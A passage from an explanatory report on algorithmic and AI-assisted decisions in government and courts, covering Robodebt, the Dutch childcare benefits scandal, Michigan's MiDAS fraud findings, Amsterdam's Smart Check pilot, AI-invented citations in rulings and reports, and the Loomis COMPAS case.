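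In early 2017, as newspapers reported false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt. Social Services gave him a new opinion by one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging as a last resort without citing any law. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 warning and falsely said that the process had since changed. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report in answer to critics, although it relied on what the departments had told him.

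Members of an appeals tribunal had also ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the draft finalised. The government changed course only after two people took their debts to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone that November.

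Senior officials in this case relied on the savings figure, even though they had been told that the method was unsound. Their trust had little to do with how people judge a machine's advice.

### What Australia paid

In 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the remaining averaged debts, A$1.751 billion in all. It also settled a class action for about A$112 million in further payments. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. The replacement settlement is worth A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will benefit, by roughly A$3,800 each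 on average, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The Australian Department of Social Services expected payments to start before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*).

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had forecast. The commission learned that a number of people had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports at least three known deaths.

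The commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted agencies to open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government has accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

Holding individuals to account has been harder. The commission referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission. That agency's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of them, both former senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal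 trial.

### A Dutch risk score without a reason

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a model trained on past applications to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Unlike Robodebt, which issued debts without an official's review, the Dutch system had officials review the highest-scoring applications by hand. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that nobody told these officials why an application had scored highly.

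An official in that position knows only that the computer has found something suspicious. She can't check whether the suspicion rests on a wrong input or an irrelevant fact, so if she finds nothing wrong in a file, she may think she just hasn't found the problem yet. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the hotline screeners who resisted wrong scores could look up much of the family history behind those scores. Dutch parents were no better informed than the officials. The authority often would not tell them what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

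Until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials had a reason to check that an applicant was living legally in the country, but foreign nationality is not evidence that someone has filled in a childcare form incorrectly.

Selecting people this way can also produce evidence that appears to justify it, which is another case of the selective labels problem. Suppose 10 per cent of Dutch and 10 per cent of foreign applicants make a mistake. If officials check 50 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 150 of every 1,000 foreign ones, they will find 5 mistakes in the first group and 15 in the second. Anyone who counts unchecked applications as correct will conclude that foreign applicants are three times as likely to make mistakes, and a model trained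 on those records will select them for checks even more often.

Much of the harm came from what officials did after a check. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature or a fee paid late, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Some of them had never had a high score but were affected because a separate fraud team stopped payments to every client of childminding agencies it suspected. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the team's treatment of 232 such families. Inquiries have not established how much of the total damage the model caused, so the term "algorithm scandal" describes only part of the affair.

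The families' lawyer, two members of parliament and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws made the affair public. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax authority. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the same four parties formed another government under him a year later. The state promised each affected parent at least €30,000 and has recognised tens of thousands of parents as affected. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

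Human review did not protect these families, but the inquiries don't show that the reviewers were biased or lazy. Officials weren't told why a family had been flagged, and they took the law to be all-or-nothing, so even a careful official had little room to correct the model. The stereotype was already in the score, whereas the selective adherence in the Dutch teacher experiment came from the participants' own stereotypes.

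### Michigan's fraud findings with and without a person

Unlike these cases, Michigan's allows a rough comparison between decisions with and without a human check. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The state wanted to remove its staff's doubts from the process as well as reduce their workload. A consultant had recommended automation partly to change an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants.

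In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS determined fraud. The software compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged income over fortnights. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an old address or an online account they no longer used. Anyone who didn't reply within 10 or 14 days was treated by default as guilty of intentional fraud. So was anyone who denied deceit but ticked "I needed the money" as the reason for believing that benefits were due.

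The penalty was up to four times the overpayment. In one case the agency demanded that a woman who had not answered her questionnaire repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The agency could also take people's tax refunds and part of their wages.

After lawsuits and pressure from a member of Congress, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that people had not appealed. The agency published these final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

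| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program resolved the case | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer program started the case and an investigator took it further | 22,589 | 44% |

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the investigators did some good, since findings handled by a person were about half as likely to be wrong as those made by the software alone. But an error rate of 44 per cent is still too high. Many of the investigators were applying the software's logic, since the court found that staff could make fraud decisions using the same decision trees as MiDAS.

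At an earlier stage of the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had re-examined 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The other reversals amounted to only about 13 per cent of the cases re-examined. Most of the errors in cases involving staff apparently came from a rule that staff had no authority to question.

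The gap between 85 and 44 per cent is also a doubtful measure of what the investigators added. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, and the program may have kept those in which the claimant never replied. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply, so such cases would have raised the automatic group's reversal rate regardless of what an investigator would have concluded. A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Wrongly finding intent was still a serious error, because it turned an overpayment into fraud and brought the penalty.

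The line between automatic findings and those a person worked on is blurred. A person could carry out any stage of a case except producing the questionnaire, so an employee might record that no reply had come and leave the rest to the software. In January 2017 the state counted 22,427 automatic findings and had reversed 93 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). By August the count had grown to 40,195, about 64 per cent of the findings under review. In court, the agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of its findings might have come from automatic decisions. Bridge Michigan's *Michiganders falsely accused of jobless fraud to share in $20M settlement* (2024) reports that the state has acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. The people who sued eventually dropped their claim that there had been almost no human review and argued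 instead that the review was cursory. An official who reads "a member of staff was involved" in an audit should ask what that person could see and change.

In all, Michigan reversed about 44,000 findings, began refunding $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. It had turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. For years before that, the errors had made the system look successful. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency's penalty fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Robodebt's managers likewise judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, both of which increase when the software accuses more people, rightly or wrongly.

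A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The claimants' law firm says that more than 3,000 people will share it. The agency had wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to present their case, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The remaining plaintiffs in the federal case did not succeed against the agency's supervisors. In 2023 an appeals court held two supervisors immune because no earlier case had clearly established that MiDAS's forms and notices were unlawful.

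### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. From 2021 it developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 pieces of data to select the welfare applications that most needed investigation. A person would then investigate, as in the childcare benefits system. But the city analysed the model for bias before using it, and published an entry in a public register of algorithms. In that entry, it predicted that Smart Check would choose cases better than a member of staff, and would treat groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic, including age, nationality and country of birth.

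The first version of Amsterdam's model showed bias in testing. A common way to measure bias is to compare how often the model flags people in each group whose applications have nothing wrong with them. If it flags 300 of 1,000 such women and 200 of 1,000 such men, it wrongly flags women 1.5 times as often as men. Developers can reduce this kind of gap by giving some past cases more weight when they train the model. Amsterdam revised its model until the results looked acceptable.

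The city then piloted the revised model on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported an investigation of the project by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*. According to *MIT Technology Review*, the pilot showed that the system was not fair or effective enough, and the city abandoned it.

A model can pass a test on old cases and fail on new ones for several reasons. Past investigations cover only the applications that staff found suspicious, so the training data leave out most ordinary applicants. Groups also overlap, so a correction that narrows the gap between nationalities may widen the one between men and women. A pilot also produces few wrongful flags in each group, so its results depend partly on chance. Only live cases could have revealed the problem, and the pilot let the city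 find it while few people were at risk.

Outsiders did much of the investigating in Rotterdam, which had used a risk score for welfare fraud since 2018. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) recount how reporters at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, tested it on anonymised data and published an article in 2023 that called it invasive and biased. In Amsterdam, officials acted on the results of their own pilot. Robodebt also had a pilot, and its results were bad enough to justify stopping the scheme, but officials did not act on them.

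Even so, dropping Smart Check may not have made welfare checks fairer, because the applications went back to staff, whom the city had expected to treat groups less equally than the model. The model did not meet the city's standard in the pilot, but that result is not evidence that the staff met it.

### What an inquiry leaves out

Governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so the cases they examine can't show how often such systems fail. Suppose 100 agencies introduce a scoring tool, and in 45 of them managers overrule a serious objection from a lawyer or member of staff. If five tools later cause a scandal, and all five are among the 45, every inquiry will find an ignored warning. The warnings are still worth knowing about, since none of the other 55 tools failed. But the risk of a scandal after a warning is one in nine, and someone who read only the inquiries could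 think it was certain.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In experiments in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who learned how an event had turned out thought it had been more predictable all along. The alarm bells that the Royal Commission said were "ringing loud and clear" about Robodebt in 2016 may have been less clear at the time, because managers in a large department receive many complaints about new computer systems. Hindsight is less likely to have exaggerated the importance of the legal advice, which was specific, correct and given before the scheme began, and officials do not usually conceal advice they consider unimportant.

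Inquiries can reach different conclusions about the same people. The Royal Commission found that another of the six officials it referred had knowingly taken part in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. The anti-corruption agency cleared that official, applying the legal definition of corrupt conduct and its own standard of proof. The inquiries' findings about what the software did are more certain than their findings about what people intended, because anyone can repeat the averaging calculation.

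The kind of error that comes to light also depends on the system. A court's needless detentions are hidden, unlike its mistaken releases. With benefits it is closer to the reverse, because people can complain about false debts but nobody reports an undetected fraud. Inquiries into benefits therefore tend to find that the system was too harsh. In Robodebt's case there was little fraud to weigh against the false debts, since the commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule.

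Inquiries seldom measure how well people did the same job without the software, but there is a rough figure for Michigan. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had turned off automatic fraud findings, judges reversed or changed its decisions in 41 per cent of the appeals they heard. People are more likely to appeal wrong decisions, they often bring new evidence, and the figure covers more than fraud, so it is not the error rate of the agency's staff. It is still close to the 44 per cent for the MiDAS cases that an investigator had handled.

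## Language models in courts and government offices

Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands chose to adopt their benefit systems, so inquiries could later ask who had approved them. Language models often reach an office without such a decision. A law clerk can paste a question into a free chatbot, and search engines now put AI-written answers above their results even when the user doesn't want one. In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited a made-up case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the story.

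### Advice in the form of an argument

Researchers can compare thousands of risk scores with what happened later, as they have for the PSA, and learn roughly how far to rely on them. A language model's advice may be a ten-page memo, with reasons and citations, on a question that nobody has asked before, and it has no known error rate. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve this because, as Vardi and Sedoc point out, a model may express high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when the user rewords the question.

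Reasons and citations ought to make advice easier to check, but how much they help depends on the kind of mistake.

| Flaw in a draft ruling | What a reader must do to find it |
|---|---|
| It cites a case that doesn't exist | Look up the citation |
| It quotes words that a real case doesn't contain | Search the case for the words |
| It misstates what a real case decided | Read the case |
| It leaves out a case that matters | Do the research again |

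Suppose a draft cites 20 cases, and a clerk needs one minute to look up each case, 15 minutes to read it, and eight hours to research the question from scratch. She can rule out invented cases in 20 minutes. Checking that none are misstated takes another five hours. To be sure that nothing is missing, she must do the eight hours of research she hoped the draft would save.

Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, give an example of the last kind of flaw. They asked Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, whether a federal agency had properly answered objections when it repealed its environmental rules. In 18 minutes the model found 88,800 public comments, worked through more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo with exact citations. Ho and Martin learned only by inspecting the record of its steps that it had kept just the top ten results of each search. A judge who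 read only the memo could not have known if those searches had missed an objection raised by one group.

A draft can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. In *Judging AI* (2025), Judge Xavier Rodriguez describes giving an AI tool the record of a challenge to a Texas election law after his own ruling in the case was public. The trial had about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Only two or three pages of the tool's 12-page draft were relevant. The draft applied the same legal standard as the judge, but he suspects this was because the side arguing for that standard had filed more briefs. The model he used is old now, and newer ones would probably include less irrelevant material. Sensitivity to the volume of briefing may be harder to remove, since Ho and Martin saw a recent model divide its questions for a hearing among the issues in proportion to the space each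 took up in the briefs.

### Who uses them, and for what

In December 2025 researchers at Northwestern University, working with Judge Rodriguez and others, wrote to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. According to the legal news site LawSites, 61.6 per cent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only 5.4 per cent used one daily and 17 per cent weekly.

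The researchers give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. Judges who are keen on AI, or alarmed by it, may have been more likely to reply. Of the 502 judges asked, about 69 are known to use AI and 390 didn't answer. The true share of users would be 14 per cent if none of those 390 use AI and 91 per cent if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but with a response rate of 22 per cent, a wide range of values between them remains possible.

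The share of judges who said they didn't use AI also depended on how the researchers asked. When the question listed particular products, 38 per cent said they never used any of them, but when it listed tasks, 51 per cent said they didn't use AI in their work. Some judges apparently use the AI search in Westlaw, a legal database, without thinking of it as AI, much as the lawyers in Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues' interviews didn't recognise their own tools as algorithms.

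Thirty per cent of judges used AI for legal research, and 15.5 per cent used it to review documents. Only 1.8 per cent, about two judges, used it to draft orders or opinions, and the same share said they used it to "make decisions". Another 4.5 per cent used it to "inform decisions", a phrase that could cover many different uses.

Judges preferred legal products such as Westlaw's to general chatbots, perhaps because they knew the vendor, which is a weak reason for trust. Ho and Martin cite an evaluation Ho co-wrote, in which leading AI legal-research products gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The products have changed since then, but in a later test one of Westlaw's tools found fewer than half as many federal crimes as Google's general research tool and listed 121 provisions that don't exist.

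About 40 per cent of judges said others in their chambers used AI for research, but judges can report only the use they know about, and one was "not certain" whether staff used it at all. A quarter had no official AI policy, a fifth banned AI outright, and nearly half said court administrators had offered no training. One judge's clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version, which cited 11 cases, ten of them fake.

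Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44 per cent of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court staff from 96 countries said they had used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the figures cannot be generalised to the world's courts.

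Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 people who worked in health, education, social care and the emergency services, and reported in 2024 that 22 per cent used a language model or similar tool. A project that year gave 20,000 British civil servants an AI assistant inside their office software, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The business department evaluated its own staff's use of the same assistant and found no evidence that the time saved had made them more productive.

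### Two withdrawn rulings

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued a ruling in a case about a drug company's statements to investors. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. The ruling attributed statements to the defendants that they hadn't made, quoted passages that the cited decisions didn't contain, and wrongly stated that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Neals withdrew the ruling the day after the lawyers wrote.

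In his reply to the Senate, Neals (2025) explained that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His chambers banned this, but he had told staff about the ban only orally. He also wrote that someone had posted an early draft before the usual review. Searching for each citation might not have been enough to catch the errors, because many of them concerned real cases, and someone had to read the decisions to check their outcomes.

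The errors in Judge Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi were easier to catch. On 20 July 2025 he temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It also quoted words that weren't in the law. Anyone who compared the order with the first pages of the complaint and the text of the law would have noticed errors.

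Wingate (2025) told the Senate that a clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that an early draft had gone out by mistake. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printout of each cited case. The printout requirement is a good rule because staff have to find each case to print it, which should expose any that don't exist.

Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee, had asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI, whether anyone had entered confidential information into it, and whether they would put the original orders back on the public record. Both judges said that no one had entered confidential information, and both declined to restore the original orders because people might cite them. Their concern was reasonable, but copies marked "withdrawn" would have addressed it and let outsiders study what had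 gone wrong.

Wingate's explanation later looked incomplete. He had replaced the faulty order within three days and relied on the replacement when he blocked the law for longer. On appeal, judges found that the replacement also cited a nonexistent case, according to the ruling quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan commentary. Either his normal review missed an invented case, or the replacement skipped that review and posting the wrong draft was only part of the problem.

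In October 2026 the appeals court overturned Wingate's decision, citing poor legal reasoning as well as the fabrications, and gave the case to another judge. It wrote that either the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A judge who signs an AI draft takes responsibility for its reasoning as well as its citations, and outsiders can't tell whether the reasoning came from the judge or the AI.

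Both judges had a review process that somebody skipped, but a judge working alone may have none. Dechert also describes an Oklahoma judge who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and had drafted an order citing two cases that don't exist. The error may also begin outside the court. Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that a Georgia trial judge signed an order, written by the plaintiffs' lawyer, that cited an invented authority. Courts have long asked the winning side to draft the order, and the practice depends on somebody at the court reading it. In each of these cases, a clerk with a legal database could have found the invented citations in minutes.

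### Invented references in government reports

A report to a ministry may have no reader with a reason to check it, as the losing party in a court case does. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a welfare-law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist. It also included an invented quotation from the court case that had helped to end Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

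The department said that the findings had not changed. But the new version often replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

The White House had a similar embarrassment in May 2025, when the news site NOTUS found that a federal report on children's health cited at least seven studies that don't exist. An epidemiologist listed as the author of one said she hadn't written it. Officials blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the document. In Canada, an education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador cited at least 15 sources that reporters couldn't find. One was a film that appears only as a made-up example in a university's guide to writing references. A language model is the most likely explanation for the plan's citations, but nobody has proved that one was used.

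In all these cases, a junior official could have looked up each reference before publication, which would have taken a day or two. The Australian department might have assumed that Deloitte had done this, and Deloitte's partners might have assumed that their staff had. A report can have several readers without any of them opening a source if each trusts the one before.

### Why a count of errors is not an error rate

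Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about content invented by AI. He had recorded 1,398 cases by early May 2026. The total had passed 2,000 by late October, according to *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026). The United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to figures from the same database in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*.

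These figures show that the problem is common, but not that language models are becoming less reliable or how likely any one document is to contain an error. Calculating an error rate requires the number of AI-assisted documents and the number of faulty ones, and nobody knows either number.

A database of briefs that courts have caught citing invented cases can grow faster even as AI-assisted briefs become less likely to cite one. Suppose that in one year lawyers and litigants file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs, 4 per cent of them cite an invented case, and courts notice half of those. The database gains 200 entries. The next year they file 40,000 such briefs, only 2 per cent cite an invented case, and courts, now more alert, notice three-quarters of those. The database gains 600 entries, three times as many as the year before.

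The count also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to find. Of 3,609 recorded errors that Legal Reader describes, 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent were false descriptions of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. A judge can confirm in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but may mistake a subtle misreading of a real case for a lawyer's ordinary error. The breakdown doesn't include omitted cases.

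Errors by judges are probably the hardest to count. An opposing lawyer has a professional interest in exposing a fake citation in a brief, but a party who has just won has no reason to look for one in the ruling. Charlotin's list does include some decision-makers, such as a Quebec arbitrator whose award a court annulled in April 2026 because it relied on four cases and a scholarly work that don't exist. To estimate how often this happens, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of rulings, which is tedious but possible because rulings are public.

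### An AI clerk in Los Angeles and Riverside

Some courts have adopted language models openly. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began a pilot of software from the start-up Learned Hand. The software combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six civil judges and their research attorneys can use it to summarise motions, research the law and draft tentative rulings, which tell the parties how a judge is inclined to rule. The software can work from samples of a judge's own writing and links its statements to their sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Judges must review and edit any draft before adopting it.

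Riverside County's pilot is smaller, at $10,000 compared with roughly $314,000 for the other pilot. Seven civil and probate attorneys have access, mainly for research memos. The court's chief executive said the attorneys were "kicking the tires" and not drafting tentative rulings, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

Litigants learn little about the courts' use of AI. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written a document entirely, so a ruling that AI drafted and a judge edited needs no disclosure. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew of tests on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said that the court was testing on motions that judges had already decided, and was months or years away from putting such a tool into service. That seems to conflict with the court's earlier statement that judges must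 edit drafts before adopting them as tentative rulings, and the contract allows tests on live cases.

Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it hasn't published the results. Los Angeles officials plan to evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards they apply to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but they haven't said what score would count as a pass. Riverside has set no criteria for expansion. This is pressing because the Los Angeles contract also covers criminal motions, including attempts to exclude evidence and challenges to convictions, although the court says it isn't using the tool for them.

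Decided motions are a sensible place to start, since a bad draft can't hurt anyone. But comparing the draft with the old ruling shows only how often the software agrees with a judge. The greater worry is how reading a draft affects a judge. "Psychologically that has become your reference point," one Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told the newspaper. To test this, the court could plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the judges catch, or randomly choose which judges see a draft, as the Pakistani chatbot trial did with its tool. Judges could also write down a provisional view before reading the draft, though that would take some of the time they hoped to save.

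### The case for using them and the case against

According to the company Learned Hand, the Los Angeles court receives about 1.2 million cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, or about 2,000 cases per officer. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, remembers that when he was a law clerk, cases sat on his desk for almost a year because he couldn't find five free hours to read the papers. Waiting that long for a ruling also harms people, though no database records the harm.

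Courts cannot keep AI out by refusing to use it. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that more than a third of this year's non-debt civil suits in two California counties showed signs of AI drafting. Use rose most steeply among people without lawyers. Ho and Martin argue that judges who have never experimented with these tools will be poorly placed to question how litigants use them. They want courts to run a secure site where staff can compare models before relying on one.

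The models are also good and getting better. Ho and Martin describe a blinded study in which contract-law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in about 75 per cent of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5 per cent of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40 per cent of one professor's answers. In another test, a system from Ho's Stanford laboratory repeated a search of federal law whose results a Supreme Court justice had published as a 43-page appendix. In under an hour, it found 93 per cent of the justice's entries and at least eight plausible ones that he had missed, including a provision that the Supreme Court struck down about ten years later.

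Several judges fear that their successors will lose the skill to check AI's work. One judge in the federal survey wrote that "the undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030". Thirteen judges who had adopted AI early also mentioned its effect on young lawyers' training, in interviews for the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*. Nobody has yet measured this loss of skill in courts. But if it happens, it will weaken the checking that all the courts' assurances depend on, because a clerk who has never researched a question unaided is unlikely to notice what a draft leaves out.

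The models may also influence the law in ways that can't be seen in any single ruling. Their answers depend on training choices that developers don't publish, and Ho and Martin cite research showing that a model's reading of a legal phrase can change with the wording of the question. A slant in a model that courts in ten states use could affect thousands of cases, many more than a clerk with odd opinions working for one judge. AI companies are also parties to lawsuits, and Ho and Martin warn that a company could learn what a judge thinks of its case from the judge's questions to its chatbot. Contracts that forbid companies to keep such data would remove much of that risk, but a judge using a personal account has no such contract.

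Public confidence may suffer first. In the poll of Californians, far more people would trust a human clerk than software to summarise a case, and courts that keep quiet about their pilots risk confirming that suspicion when someone finds out. In Mississippi, the teachers, parents and students who sued didn't write the order with the invented plaintiffs, but they now have to argue their case again before a different judge. Unless a further appeal succeeds, the state can enforce the law in the meantime.

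## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

The Mississippi order went out under a judge's name, so the appeals court could hold the judge responsible for it. Most laws on advisory algorithms rely on the same arrangement, allowing officials to use an algorithm's advice as long as a person makes the final decision or can change it. Lawmakers who set this condition assume that the person can tell good advice from bad and will act on the difference. Experiments and records can test that assumption about human behaviour.

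### Eric Loomis's secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him a high risk for misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

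Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The company that made the tool, then called Northpointe, treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described a group of similar people rather than him, and that it took account of his sex. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

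On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any errors. On group data, the court held that a judge could use a score to help reach an individualized sentence if it was only one factor among several. On sex, the court accepted that men reoffend more often than women, and that a tool that left out sex would therefore give inaccurate scores for both.

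The court then set limits. A judge may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk people from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of supervision. The score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Every report containing a COMPAS score must carry five cautions:

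- the company keeps the weighting of the factors secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its designers meant it for corrections staff, not for sentencing

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

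### Considering a score without relying on it

The right to check the answers would have helped Lamonte Mims's prosecutor, because that file contained a wrong input. It doesn't help a defendant when the answers are correct and the error is in the formula. Loomis could dispute the number of his arrests, but not how many points each one added.

The justices also had trouble understanding the formula. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, although she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get." She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

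Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wanted to make clear that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That line is hard to draw in practice. Suppose a judge refuses probation to anyone whose chance of reoffending she puts above 40 per cent. She estimates 35 per cent from the file, then sees a score that puts the chance at 60 per cent. If she gives the score a weight of 0.3, her estimate rises to 35 + 0.3 × 25 = 42.5 per cent, and she refuses probation. The score was one factor among many and had less than half the weight of her own view, yet it changed her decision. Any weight above zero will change the outcome for some defendants near the threshold.

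In Loomis's case the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. The judge may have been right, given the defendant's record. But nobody can check such a statement, and people are bad at judging how much they rely on advice. The legal and police professionals whom Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues surveyed said they were sceptical of algorithms, but as a group they gave an algorithm's forecasts of reoffending at least as much weight as a judge's.

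The cautions are also vague. A judge who reads that some studies have "raised questions" doesn't learn how large the error might be, or whether to adjust this defendant's score by one point or five. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues quote a 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment warning that court endorsements such as this one "communicate to judges that the tools are in fact reliable". If so, the ruling may have raised trust in COMPAS more than its cautions lowered it.

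### When a score counts as the decision

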